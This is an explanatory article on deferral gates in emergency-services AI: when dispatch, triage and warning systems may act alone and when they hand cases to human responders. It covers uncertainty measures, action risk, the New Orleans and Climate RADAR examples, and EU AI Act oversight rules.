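# When Emergency AI Should Act Alone and When It Should Defer to Human Responders

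## What a deferral gate is and where emergency services use AI

A deferral gate is a rule that lets an AI system act alone when its estimated uncertainty is low and sends the case to a human responder when it is high. The responder may be a dispatcher, a triage nurse, a clinician or an incident commander. Emergency services now use AI to transcribe and classify calls, sort patients by urgency, issue warnings and assess damage, and researchers have proposed deferral gates as a safeguard for such systems. How well the safeguard works depends on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate and on how the responder handles the case.

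### One call through the gate

Suppose a woman calls 911 because her husband has slumped at the kitchen table and is talking nonsense. The television is on and she is speaking fast. Speech-recognition software turns her voice into text, and a classifier, a program that has learned from past calls, uses the text to estimate probabilities: 55% that the call needs an ambulance at once, 35% that it needs a clinician's assessment the same day, and 10% that it belongs on the non-emergency line. The gate converts these into an uncertainty signal, which can be any number that indicates the system may be wrong. The simplest is 100% minus the highest probability, which here is 45%. That is well above the service's threshold of 10%, so the system does not act, and the call goes to a dispatcher with the transcript. If the line had been clear and the woman had said that one side of his face had drooped,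 the classifier might have given the ambulance 96%. The signal would then be 4%, and the gate would let the system dispatch an ambulance without human approval.

The figures are invented, but the order of events (input, prediction, signal, threshold, then action or handover) is the same in any gate of this kind. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a paper on software built on large language models, calls this pattern an "assistance gate", in which the system pauses at a decision point until it receives clarification, confirmation or more input. The paper distinguishes this from a system that responds to uncertainty by switching to another automatic route. If the classifier in the example had passed the call to a second, larger classifier, that would not be deferral, because no person would be involved.

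In *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026), people step in when uncertainty meets a condition that policy has already defined, rather than constantly or on a schedule. The paper also recognizes that people can add uncertainty, as when a dispatcher mishears an address.

### Terms for judging a gate

Entropy is more informative than the leftover probability because it measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. However, entropy doesn't measure whether the prediction is correct. If a classifier puts 99% on the wrong category, entropy will be very low and the gate will let the call through.

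So a service needs to know how the signal relates to real mistakes, which it can measure in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. A system can have one without the other. If it attaches 90% confidence to every call and gets nine in ten right, its calibration is perfect, but the signal is useless to a gate because it is the same for right and wrong calls. A system may also be overconfident throughout and still rank its mistakes correctly, and the service can then compensate by moving the threshold.

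Coverage is the share of cases the system handles without deferring, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If a centre takes 1,000 calls and the system handles 600 of them alone and gets 12 of those wrong, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 2%. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, and it should also lower selective risk if the signal distinguishes cases the system is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong.

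Selective risk counts all errors alike, but an emergency service needs to distinguish under-triage, which means rating a case as less urgent than it is, from over-triage, which means rating it as more urgent. A selective risk of 2% could reflect twelve missed strokes or twelve needless ambulances.

Averages are even more misleading when emergencies are rare. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) studies the hub in Cwmbran that sends specialist critical care teams to patients across Wales. Nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day come into the control centre. A clinician and an allocator monitor the list in 12-hour shifts, and the service sends a team to about 15 incidents a day. A program that never recommended a team would agree with the staff on more than 99% of calls but miss every patient who needed one.

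### Advising, acting unless stopped, acting alone

A gate only applies to a system that can act, and much of the AI in emergency services cannot. An advisory system makes a recommendation, and nothing happens until a responder accepts it. Other systems act unless someone stops them. For example, the software might select an ambulance, show the dispatcher what it is about to do, and send the vehicle after twenty seconds if nobody cancels. A system that acts alone sends the ambulance or the evacuation message before anyone has looked at the case. The same software can have a different level of autonomy for each action. It might transcribe calls alone, advise on urgency, and have no power to dispatch. A gate can also combine two levels, so that the system acts alone on calls below the threshold and advises on those above it.

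In practice, a system designed for one level can end up operating at another. A twenty-second window protects patients only if someone is free to look at the screen, and during a surge an "unless stopped" system becomes one that acts alone. Something similar can happen with systems that only advise. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) considers remote triage, in which a system assesses casualties from a distance and shows the operator a category and a confidence score for each. Current prototypes handle movement, blood, dirt, skin tone and partly hidden bodies poorly, and a single score hides the differences between these problems. The operator is left with a decision to approve. The log records the approval but not how uncertain the category was, so if the patient dies, the operator appears responsible. The paper calls this position the "moral crumple zone", where a person absorbs the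 blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

Research does not always distinguish between the levels either. *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026) reviews 198 studies published between 2010 and 2025. It defines emergency response automation in one place as technology that supports or partly replaces human decisions, and in another as automatically starting and carrying out emergency measures with minimal human intervention. A finding about "automation" could therefore concern a map on a commander's screen or a valve that closes by itself.

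### Why emergencies are hard for a gate

In many settings deferral is the cautious choice because it only takes up a professional's time. In an emergency it also delays help for the patient. Deferral does not help the husband at the kitchen table until a dispatcher picks up the call, and if he is having a stroke, he is losing brain tissue while he waits.

One answer is to take a protective action when uncertainty is high, instead of pausing. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends that industrial operators who watch for gas leaks trigger a safety barrier when the estimate is highly uncertain, with an independent emergency shutdown system as backup. This works where the two possible errors differ greatly in the harm they cause, as a needless shutdown and an explosion do. Ambulances are a harder case because over-triage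 can hurt people too, though less visibly, since a vehicle sent to a man who fainted is not available to the next caller.

Surges in demand also make deferral harder. *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a fact sheet from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains that when a surge of calls coincides with a staff shortage, urgent and non-urgent calls go through the same queue and are delayed. April Heinze of the National Emergency Number Association said in Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* that some centres were experimenting with AI triage for such surges, for example after a major crash on a busy interstate. But a surge increases both the number of calls and the share that the gate defers. If a centre normally takes 100 calls an hour, the gate might defer 20 of them. After the crash, the centre takes 400 calls an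 hour, many from shaken people beside a noisy road, and the gate defers 40% because the audio is poor. Dispatchers then have 160 deferred calls an hour instead of 20. The telephone system may also fail, leaving the gate unable to pass calls to a dispatcher. Police1 reported that 88% of emergency communication centres had at least one outage in the past year, up from 75% the year before.

Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from or was tested on and those it now handles. Disasters almost always produce it, since no two floods or fires are quite alike. Liu and colleagues list uncertainty under distribution shift among the field's persistent problems, together with limited stress-testing. In *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?*, a narrative review of 27 works, Shams adds that few studies look at how AI performs when several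 disasters strike together or when communications fail. A threshold that gave 2% selective risk on last year's calls is not guaranteed to do the same during a flood.

### Where emergency services use AI now

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents thought AI should begin with routine work such as call transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers. The 42% includes centres that are still comparing products, so the share with a system in daily operation must be lower, perhaps much lower.

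Individual centres follow the pattern of using AI for routine tasks first. NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), which draws on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders, credits AI tools with cutting non-emergency call volume by up to 40% at Jeffcom 911 in Colorado and by 36% on average in Monterey County, California. These are large reductions for centres short of staff, but they don't measure how often the software sorted calls correctly, and a call about chest pain that it wrongly kept on the non-emergency line would count towards the reduction.

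A regional dispatch centre in Massachusetts planned to phase in AI for non-emergency calls, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). New Orleans has used AI translation and transcription during the wait for an interpreter, its 911 director told NTIA. Some services also use AI on medical calls, including Seattle's fire department, which began using it on live ones in 2023. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that experts want Seattle to suspend that use until the city completes a public evaluation.

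*Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) gives the broadest picture of how people and AI divide the work in disasters, as opposed to daily calls. It reviews 51 peer-reviewed studies and sorts them into four groups: decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. In most of the arrangements it describes, the machine proposes or sorts and a person makes the final decision. For instance, DisasterResponseGPT, a language model, produces response plans within seconds, and a human then validates them. On the AIDR platform, volunteers first label a small batch of tweets from a crisis, and the model learns from the labels and classifies the rest. In the AtomicOrchid simulation, software agents propose how to deploy relief teams while commanders supervise.

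The review's most relevant result for deferral gates comes from experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, in which participants who saw an incorrect AI prediction disagreed with it 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The experimenters proposed giving people more time when the AI's confidence is low and less when it is high. Domfeh and Dancy report that this policy, combined with explanations, improved the joint accuracy of human and machine. The policy is milder than a deferral gate because a person still sees every case, and confidence only determines how long they have. But it shares a gate's weakness, since wrong predictions made with high confidence get the least scrutiny.

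Domfeh and Dancy set out to exclude purely theoretical papers, but they say that several of the studies they discuss are mainly conceptual. They also find that many systems have been tested only narrowly, on particular types of disaster, and they list human oversight of automated loops as an unresolved problem. Shams similarly finds, from a smaller sample, that most of the work is conceptual or experimental, with little validation in real emergencies. Shams adds that researchers have paid little attention to how decision-makers judge when to rely on an AI output and when to override it. Decision-makers can over-trust a system by following it when it is wrong, or under-trust it by ignoring it when it is right.

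It is hard to establish how many deployed emergency systems contain an explicit uncertainty gate. Vendors need not publish their thresholds, and counts of centres that use AI do not distinguish software that defers when uncertain from software that never does. Some of the research closest to dispatch deliberately stops short of a gate. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026) presents a model that estimates ambulance travel times and the uncertainty of each estimate. It proposes using high uncertainty to prompt a review at the dispatcher's discretion, not to drive automated dispatch. It recommends a prospective study next, to measure how the estimates affect dispatchers' decisions and patients' outcomes. In Wales, Wilson and colleagues studied the control room before anyone had built an algorithm, to find out whether one would be useful there. They identified three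 decision steps in the hub's work and concluded that the earliest was the most promising place for unobtrusive help.

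## Deciding which actions the system may take alone

A threshold controls how often the system acts on a wrong answer, but the harm from each wrong answer depends on the action. Suppose a centre tunes its gate to a selective risk of 1%, and the system handles 1,000 cases alone. If it texts callers that their report has arrived, ten people receive a confusing text, but if it turns down requests for an ambulance, ten patients who need one wait at home. The signal and the threshold could be identical for both tasks, so a service needs to choose the permitted actions before it sets the threshold.

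A stricter threshold makes a dangerous action safer only up to a point, because a classifier can be confidently wrong and still pass it. Very low error rates are also hard to demonstrate. If a system makes no errors in n consecutive cases, its true error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. To show fewer than one wrong refusal in 10,000, a service would need about 30,000 consecutive correct refusals and would have to find out what happened to each of those patients. Where a service can't gather that evidence and a mistake could kill someone, a person should make the decision regardless of the uncertainty signal.

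### Sorting actions by their consequences

A service can compare actions by how badly a mistake could hurt someone, whether staff can undo it, how many people it affects, and how much time there is to ask a person. The table compares four actions this way. Its entries are illustrative, and a real service would have to settle them with its own clinicians and commanders.

| Action | A plausible bad mistake | Can staff undo it? | People affected | Time to ask a person | Starting point |
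|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a targeted notice | A needless detour | Mostly, with a correction | Dozens to thousands | Minutes | Act alone, within limits |
| Merging duplicate calls | A separate emergency disappears into an old record | Yes, if someone notices soon | One or a few | Seconds to minutes | Act alone if the caller confirms |
| Sounding a citywide siren | Road crashes as people flee, and less trust in the next siren | No | The whole city | Usually minutes | Human approval |
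| Declining to send an ambulance | A preventable death | No, once the delay has done its damage | One patient | Minutes | Human decision |

The targeted notice belongs in the top row only if its content is mild. A message telling drivers near a flooded underpass to use the bridge instead, sent to 300 phones, would delay them by a few minutes if the water sensor was faulty. A message telling the same 300 people to leave home and drive north could send them into the flood. The software treats both as "notifications", so a service has to define the permitted action by what the message tells people to do.

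Merging duplicate calls is usually clerical, but it becomes dangerous when the software files a second crash, a hundred metres behind the first, under the existing incident. Staff can easily separate the two records once they notice the error, but they may miss it because the merged call is no longer in anyone's queue.

The main problem with a siren is the number of people it reaches. It doesn't give the reason for the alarm and can't be limited to the streets at risk, and switching it off doesn't bring back people who are already on the road. When a river flood is an hour away, asking an operator to confirm the alarm takes little of that time. Earthquake early warning is an exception, because the shaking arrives before anyone could review the alert.

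Declining to send an ambulance affects the fewest people but is still the worst candidate for autonomy. One reason, not shown in the table, is that the mistake is hard to detect. A crew sent to someone who doesn't need an ambulance finds out on arrival, but when the system wrongly declines to send one, the service may not find out unless the patient calls again or somebody traces a death back to the call. The service therefore wouldn't know how often the system wrongly declines.

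A service can therefore set different rules for sending an ambulance and for refusing one. It might let the system send one at 96%, as in the earlier example, but forbid it to refuse one even at 99.9%.

### The Climate RADAR gate

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) proposes a gate that checks consequences as well as uncertainty. The gate is part of Climate RADAR, a system for warning city residents about hazards such as flash floods and heatwaves and advising them what to do.

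The system first calculates a risk index for each region at each moment:

R = αH + βE + γV + δS

In the index, H stands for indicators of the hazard, E for how many people and how much property are exposed, V for how vulnerable they are, and S for social and behavioural signals. A Bayesian model uses past disasters to estimate a range of plausible values for each of the four weights, so the index comes with a measure of its uncertainty. A large language model then writes recommendations for residents, volunteers or city staff, and automatic checks compare them with local rules and with the index.

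The gate applies three tests before the system may act:

1. Uncertainty must be at or below a set limit.
2. Potential harm must be at or below a set limit. Lim defines it as the number of people exposed multiplied by the severity of the hazard.
3. Enough of the "safety budget" must remain to cover the action.

If all three checks pass, the system can move equipment into position, send targeted notices or generate route guidance. If any of them fails, the case goes to an operator with the evidence, including the data sources, the model version and the uncertainty estimate. The system logs the case either way.

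A safety budget caps what the system may do, however certain it is. In one of Lim's examples, push notifications may reach at most 20% of the people at risk in the first two minutes, and the system alerts more people as confidence and corroboration grow. If 10,000 people live below a dam and a gauge suddenly reports a dangerous level, 2,000 of them get the first message. The other 8,000 avoid a false alarm if the gauge is broken, but lose two minutes of warning if it is right. That delay may not matter in a slow flood but could matter a great deal in a flash flood.

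Another budget requires the system to retract or correct a message within three minutes if the estimated risk falls below a "do-no-harm" level. Elderly people and people with limited mobility should get no more than two alerts an hour, to avoid fatigue. Messages should cover the languages of at least 95% of each district. Citywide sirens and shelter openings always need an operator's confirmation, however certain the system is.

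The harm test multiplies exposure by severity, which measures how dangerous the flood is, not how dangerous a mistaken message would be. A severe flood near a large population would fail the test every time, so an operator would have to approve even a harmless notice about an underpass when operators are busiest. It would make more sense to score each action separately, by the consequences of taking it wrongly and of taking it too late.

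### What the Climate RADAR results measure

The autonomous gate is a plan, which Lim calls a roadmap from decision support towards "selectively autonomous action". The future work Lim lists includes letting the system issue local pre-alerts or position resources by itself.

In results that Lim attributes to 52 participants, the share of people who carried out the recommended protective action rose from 41.9% to 79.4%, and the typical response time fell from 20.3 minutes to 11.7. These large differences are good evidence that people respond better to specific instructions than to a text reading "Flood risk in your area". But they don't show how often the three tests would have let the system act, or how often it would have been wrong. Lim plans to test the system with faults such as late data or unsafe content, and to record how often safety budgets take effect and how often the system hands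 over to operators, but the paper gives no figures for either.

The main measure couldn't reveal a bad gate, because it measures how often people followed the advice, not whether the advice was right. If everyone obeyed a false alarm, the action rate would be 100%.

Lim reports that expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates, fell from 0.14 to 0.06, but the plot compares predicted risk with how often people took action. Setting a gate requires knowing whether floods happen about 80% of the time when the system puts the risk at 80%. If the system predicted an 80% risk on ten dry days and 80% of residents moved to higher ground each time, the plot would show perfect calibration.

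A notice that is low-risk for most residents can still fail particular groups. With the study's original messages, 78% of participants overall acted within 15 minutes, but only 63% of elderly participants and 66% of recent migrants did. Interviews linked the gap to unfamiliar terms and trouble finding shelters. Simpler wording, pictograms and step-by-step directions raised those groups' rates to 75% and 77%. A service that sends notices without human review won't find such gaps unless it checks who acted.

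### How New Orleans limits its call screening

New Orleans runs a system that handles some 911 callers by itself, and it controls the risk mainly by keeping the system's task very small. Director Karl Fasold said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each car crash in the parish brings 20 or more calls to 911. Those calls wait in the same queue as all the others, and call-takers can't tell them apart until they answer.

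The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), New Orleans's 911 agency, describes its rules in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). The AI tool may take a call only if someone has already reported a crash, responders know about it, every operator is busy, and the new call comes from within 200 metres of the crash. The tool then asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. A caller who says "yes" hears that the agency knows about the crash, and that anyone who was involved or has more information should stay on the line. Everyone else may hang up. The agency keeps the recording and the call data.

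OPCD doesn't mention an uncertainty threshold. Most of its conditions are facts that the centre can check afterwards, which makes the rule much easier to audit than a confidence score. Some uncertainty remains, because the software still has to recognise the word "yes" and locate the caller correctly, but the caller settles the most important question. Deferring also does little harm, because the tool only starts when all operators are busy, so a caller who says "no" returns to a wait they would have had anyway. However, Government Technology describes the tool as taking every call from within the radius, without the condition that all operators be busy. If that is right, saying "no" could delay a caller whom an operator would have answered at once.

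OPCD published these rules in response to a Shreveport Times story that described the system very differently. Its August 2026 headline said AI would answer New Orleans' 911 calls instead of a human. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) reports that the New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar versions before the newspaper corrected its story. A reader commenting on TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) asked what would happen to a caller who has to be discreet and pretends to order a pizza. Under OPCD's rules, that call goes to a person because the caller hasn't said "yes".

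A harder case is a driver who hits the traffic stopped behind the first crash, assumes it is all one accident, and says "yes". The instruction to stay on the line protects her only if she listens to the end of the message while standing on a road in shock.

OPCD has used the tool since autumn 2023 and says its compliance team has audited it heavily, but its statement doesn't include an error rate. Fasold told Government Technology that he estimates the tool saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day and that the agency is about 40% short of full staffing. There is no matching figure for how many callers hung up when they shouldn't have.

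### Automating the non-emergency line

Other centres restrict the system to certain telephone lines. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) describes short-staffed centres that use AI for non-emergency calls. In Massachusetts, Westcomm Regional Dispatch's system will also offer multilingual support, according to Firehouse.

This limit is less precise than the one in New Orleans. A non-emergency line takes noise complaints, lost property reports and questions about road closures, where mistakes do little harm. But callers choose which line to ring, and some choose the wrong one. A man with chest pain may ring the non-emergency line because he doesn't want to make a fuss. If the system keeps his call, it has in effect decided that he doesn't need an ambulance, which is the action in the bottom row of the table.

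So the service has to separate permission to answer routine questions from permission to decide that a call contains no emergency. Answering a question about a road closure is safe to automate, but ruling out an emergency is a form of triage. The service could copy the New Orleans default, under which the system finishes a call alone only if it matches a short list of routine requests, and passes every other call to a person. The system would then handle fewer calls alone and save fewer staff hours.

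### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't forbid any of the four actions in the table, but it classifies most emergency triage as "high-risk". Point 5(d) of Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers AI used to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or rank those dispatches, and to triage emergency patients. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), explains that the law regulates such systems but does not ban them.

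The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out for comment on 19 May. Examples from the draft appear in the Commission's *Essential Services* guidance, and they show that a system can be high-risk even when a human makes the decisions. Software that monitors waiting calls and alerts the call-taker to a life-threatening one is high-risk, although the call-taker decides what to do. A tool that helps a call-taker judge severity by detecting key words is also high-risk. Transcribing a poor-quality call and picking out key words falls outside point 5(d), as long as the software doesn't evaluate or classify the call. General flood and fire forecasting also falls outside that point.

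None of the Commission's examples covers duplicate crash calls. A tool like the one in New Orleans would probably count as high-risk in Europe because it sorts emergency calls and affects which callers speak to a person.

Climate RADAR is harder to classify. Lim writes that the Act treats disaster-related decision systems as high-risk, but point 5(d) is narrower and doesn't mention public warnings. Moving equipment into position is closer to being high-risk. The Commission exempts software that prepares information for positioning firefighters before a probable emergency, because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm that information. This reason would no longer apply if a gate let the system position firefighters by itself.

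The European Commission's *Article 14* text, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires high-risk systems to allow human oversight in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context of use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", a tendency to over-trust the system. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems.

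A system that acts alone below a threshold could therefore comply, but the threshold alone would not be enough. The duty to monitor also covers the cases that the system handles alone, so someone would need to watch those and have the power to intervene. No one can reverse a siren that has already sounded, so people have to oversee actions of that kind beforehand. For dispatch software, a safe state also requires that calls go to people when the system stops.

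None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including emergency calls and dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which may include triage software that counts as a medical device. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public ambulance service that installs a call classifier in 2027 could therefore run it for about three years, without significantly changing its design, before the oversight duty applies.

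## Choosing an uncertainty signal

Once a service has chosen the actions its system may take alone, the gate needs an uncertainty score to compare with the threshold. Uncertainty signals differ in how much computation they need, what access to the model they require, and which mistakes they can't detect. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 papers, compares the main families of signals. The table adapts that comparison and lists the typical number of runs for each family.

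| Signal | Model runs per case | What the service needs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, or entropy | 1 | The model's probabilities |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | One per model, often 5 | Several trained models |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Often 10 | Only the answers |
| Semantic entropy | About 10, plus up to 90 comparisons of meaning | The answers, and ideally their probabilities |
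| Stated confidence | 1 | Only the answer |
| Conformal prediction set | 1 or more, depending on the score behind it | A score for each possible answer, and past cases with known outcomes |

The number of runs matters because a caller is waiting. If one run takes two seconds, ten in a row take twenty. Running all ten at once keeps the delay to about two seconds but needs ten times the computing capacity, which a surge in calls may already be straining.

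### Highest probability and entropy

The cheapest signal is the leftover probability from the 911 example:

U = 1 − max p(y | x)

Here x is the case and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y. The formula for entropy, also called Shannon entropy, is:

H = −Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the result is in bits. For the man at the kitchen table, with probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10%, entropy is 1.34 bits, compared with a maximum of 1.58 for three categories.

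Entropy describes the alternatives better, but the decision to defer depends mainly on how likely the top answer is to be wrong. If the probabilities are well calibrated, that chance is exactly one minus the top probability. Suppose a model assigns three categories probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% on one call, and 70%, 15% and 15% on another. The top answer is more likely to be wrong on the 60% call, but the 70% call has higher entropy (1.18 bits against 0.97), so a gate based on entropy would defer it first. With only two categories, both signals always rank cases in the same order, so a service gains nothing by computing both. Neither signal accounts for how much harm a wrong answer would do.

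Both signals also miss errors that happen before the classifier runs. If the speech software turns "he's not breathing" into "he's now breathing", the classifier receives a clear sentence and may assign the wrong category a probability of 97%. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that noise from outside tools isn't in the model's parameters, so examining the model alone can't measure it.

### Uncertainty in the case and ignorance in the model

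A classifier's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Two callers may describe a slumped, confused man in identical words, though one man is having a stroke and the other has low blood sugar. No amount of training would let the classifier distinguish the two cases using those words alone. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for example because its training data included very little of the caller's dialect, and more training data could reduce it.

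An ensemble, which is a group of models trained separately for the same task, can help to tell the two apart. Lin and colleagues give the standard formula, in which θ stands for the parameters of one model and E for the average over models:

H(E[p(y | x, θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x)

The left side is the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average of the models' separate entropies and estimates the aleatoric part. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the models disagree and estimates the epistemic part.

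Take two pairs of models that must each decide whether a call needs an ambulance:

| Pair | Probability of "ambulance" from each model | Total entropy | Average of separate entropies | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Opposed | 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Both pairs average 50%, so their total entropy is the same. But the hesitant models both indicate that the information doesn't settle the question, while the opposed models give contradictory answers with certainty, so one of them must be wrong.

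The difference affects what should happen next. Lin and colleagues match ambiguity with asking for clarification, and missing knowledge with looking something up or deferring. For the hesitant pair, it may be most useful to ask the caller whether one side of the man's face has drooped. Another question can remove this uncertainty, so it is "inherent in the case" only given the information so far. For the opposed pair, another answer may not help if the models interpret it differently, so a dispatcher should take over.

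A gate has to stop the system from acting both when its predictions conflict and when they match but are equally unsure. If the gate measured only disagreement, the second case would score zero and the system would act on a guess. Disagreement is more useful for choosing where to send a case than for deciding whether to stop it.

Ensembles also fail when their members make the same mistake. Five classifiers trained on records in which call-takers regularly under-rated heart attacks in women would probably agree on the same wrong rating for such a call.

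Because separate models take a lot of computing power, developers often imitate an ensemble with a single model. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with different parts switched off at random. Test-time augmentation changes the input in ways that shouldn't alter the answer, such as rotating an image. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) compared the two methods on software that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Six rotations and flips scored 0.881, while 30 dropout runs scored 0.722 and took about three times as long. The two scores aren't entirely comparable, because Maganti measured variance for the rotated images but used mutual information, which leaves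 out aleatoric uncertainty, for dropout.

This result could plausibly carry over to damage assessment, since rotating a satellite image doesn't change whether a roof has collapsed. It is less useful for emergency calls, which have no equally safe equivalent of rotation, because rewording a caller's sentence may change what it means.

The split is harder to measure in large language models. A deployed model is usually a single set of parameters, so the formula gives zero disagreement and counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the cause is missing knowledge. One workaround is to train five adapters, small sets of extra weights that share one base model, and compare their predictions. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) includes this approach among its comparison methods.

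### Repeated answers and their meanings

A service that can't see inside a language model can ask it the same question several times, with some randomness in the wording. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) takes the share of answers in the largest group as its confidence signal:

A = (answers in the largest group) / k

Here k is the number of answers. If seven of ten runs recommend an ambulance and three recommend a same-day assessment, agreement is 70% and entropy is 0.88 bits.

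Ten runs measure agreement only coarsely. Even if all ten answers match, the model could still give a different answer up to about 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. Showing that it does so less than 1% of the time would take about 300 matching runs, too many to wait for during a call. Agreement can therefore identify unstable answers, but it can't support a very strict threshold by itself.

Counting answers also requires deciding which ones are the same. "Lay him on his side" and "put him in the recovery position" use different words for one instruction, while "14 Mill Street" and "40 Mill Street" look almost alike and send the ambulance to different houses. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before calculating entropy:

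SE = −Σ p(C | x) log p(C | x)

Each C is a group of answers with the same meaning, and p(C | x) is the combined probability of the answers in it. When the probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group replaces them. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Suppose that, of ten differently worded answers, eight recommend the recovery position and two recommend sitting the man up. Treating every wording as a separate answer gives 3.32 bits, but grouping by meaning gives 0.72. The method needs up to 90 checks for ten answers, one in each direction for each pair, and the groups will be wrong if the second model misjudges meaning.

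Semantic entropy also can't reveal an error that the model repeats consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Average semantic entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and AUROC was only 0.58. Probes, small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, scored between 0.77 and 0.92, but a service needs access to that activity to use them.

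TruthfulQA concentrates on confident errors by design, so semantic entropy should do better on an ordinary mix of calls. But people also have misconceptions about emergencies. Many believe they should put something in the mouth of a person having a seizure, which can injure that person. A model that had learned this belief might recommend it in all ten answers, and semantic entropy would then be zero.

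Comparing different models can expose some of these errors. *CoE* (2026) points out that semantic entropy calculated for one model can't show that another model is equally confident of a different answer. As with any ensemble, this only helps if the models don't share the misconception.

### A language model's stated confidence

The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. If it writes "90%", the uncertainty signal is 1 − 0.90, or 0.10. This requires almost no extra computation and works with any language model.

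A model's stated confidence is text it generates, not a reading of its internal state. Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, rounded figures, which change with the wording of the question and can shift towards what the other person seems to want. Rounding makes it hard to adjust the threshold for acting alone. If a model states either 90% or 95% for nearly every call, moving the threshold from 91% to 94% changes almost nothing, while moving it to 96% defers almost every call.

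Stated confidence can also become misleading partway through a task. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues recorded a language model's stated chance of success at each step of 300 multi-step question-answering runs. At the first step the average was 49%, although 66% of the runs succeeded. Among the 15 runs that reached a sixth step, the average was 45% but only 13% succeeded. Across their experiments, stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Taking many steps was itself a sign of trouble, and a gate can easily count them.

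A related method shows the model its own answer and reads the probability the model assigns to the word "True". This produces a finer scale than a written percentage, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

*ConfTriage* (2026) uses stated confidence to sort lung nodules by cancer risk. A general language model handled 76.5% of cases alone, and low-confidence cases went to a specialist imaging model. The paper warns that any clinical use would need an audit of the stated confidence and a way to send cases back to a human reader. Emergency services would need both at least as much, because a stroke, unlike most lung nodules, can't wait for a second opinion.

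### Entropy over words and entropy over actions

When a language model writes a message or operates software, it produces tokens, which are words or parts of words, one at a time. This allows two cheap signals, which *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) defines for an output of L tokens:

Log-perplexity = −(1/L) Σ log p(token i | everything before it)

Mean token entropy = (1/L) Σ H(distribution for token i)

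Log-perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. Mean token entropy also uses the probabilities of the alternatives at each position. Developers may shorten the calculation, as *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) does by counting only the 20 most likely tokens.

Token entropy measures a model's uncertainty about wording, which can be very different from its uncertainty about what to do. It can be high when the decision is clear, because "an ambulance is on its way" and "we're sending an ambulance" describe the same action. Average entropy can also be low when the decision is in doubt. If a 50-token instruction has 1 bit of entropy at the token that decides between "move him" and "don't move him", and almost none elsewhere, the average is about 0.02 bits. Using the highest value instead of the average would catch this uncertainty, but would also flag harmless choices between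 synonyms.

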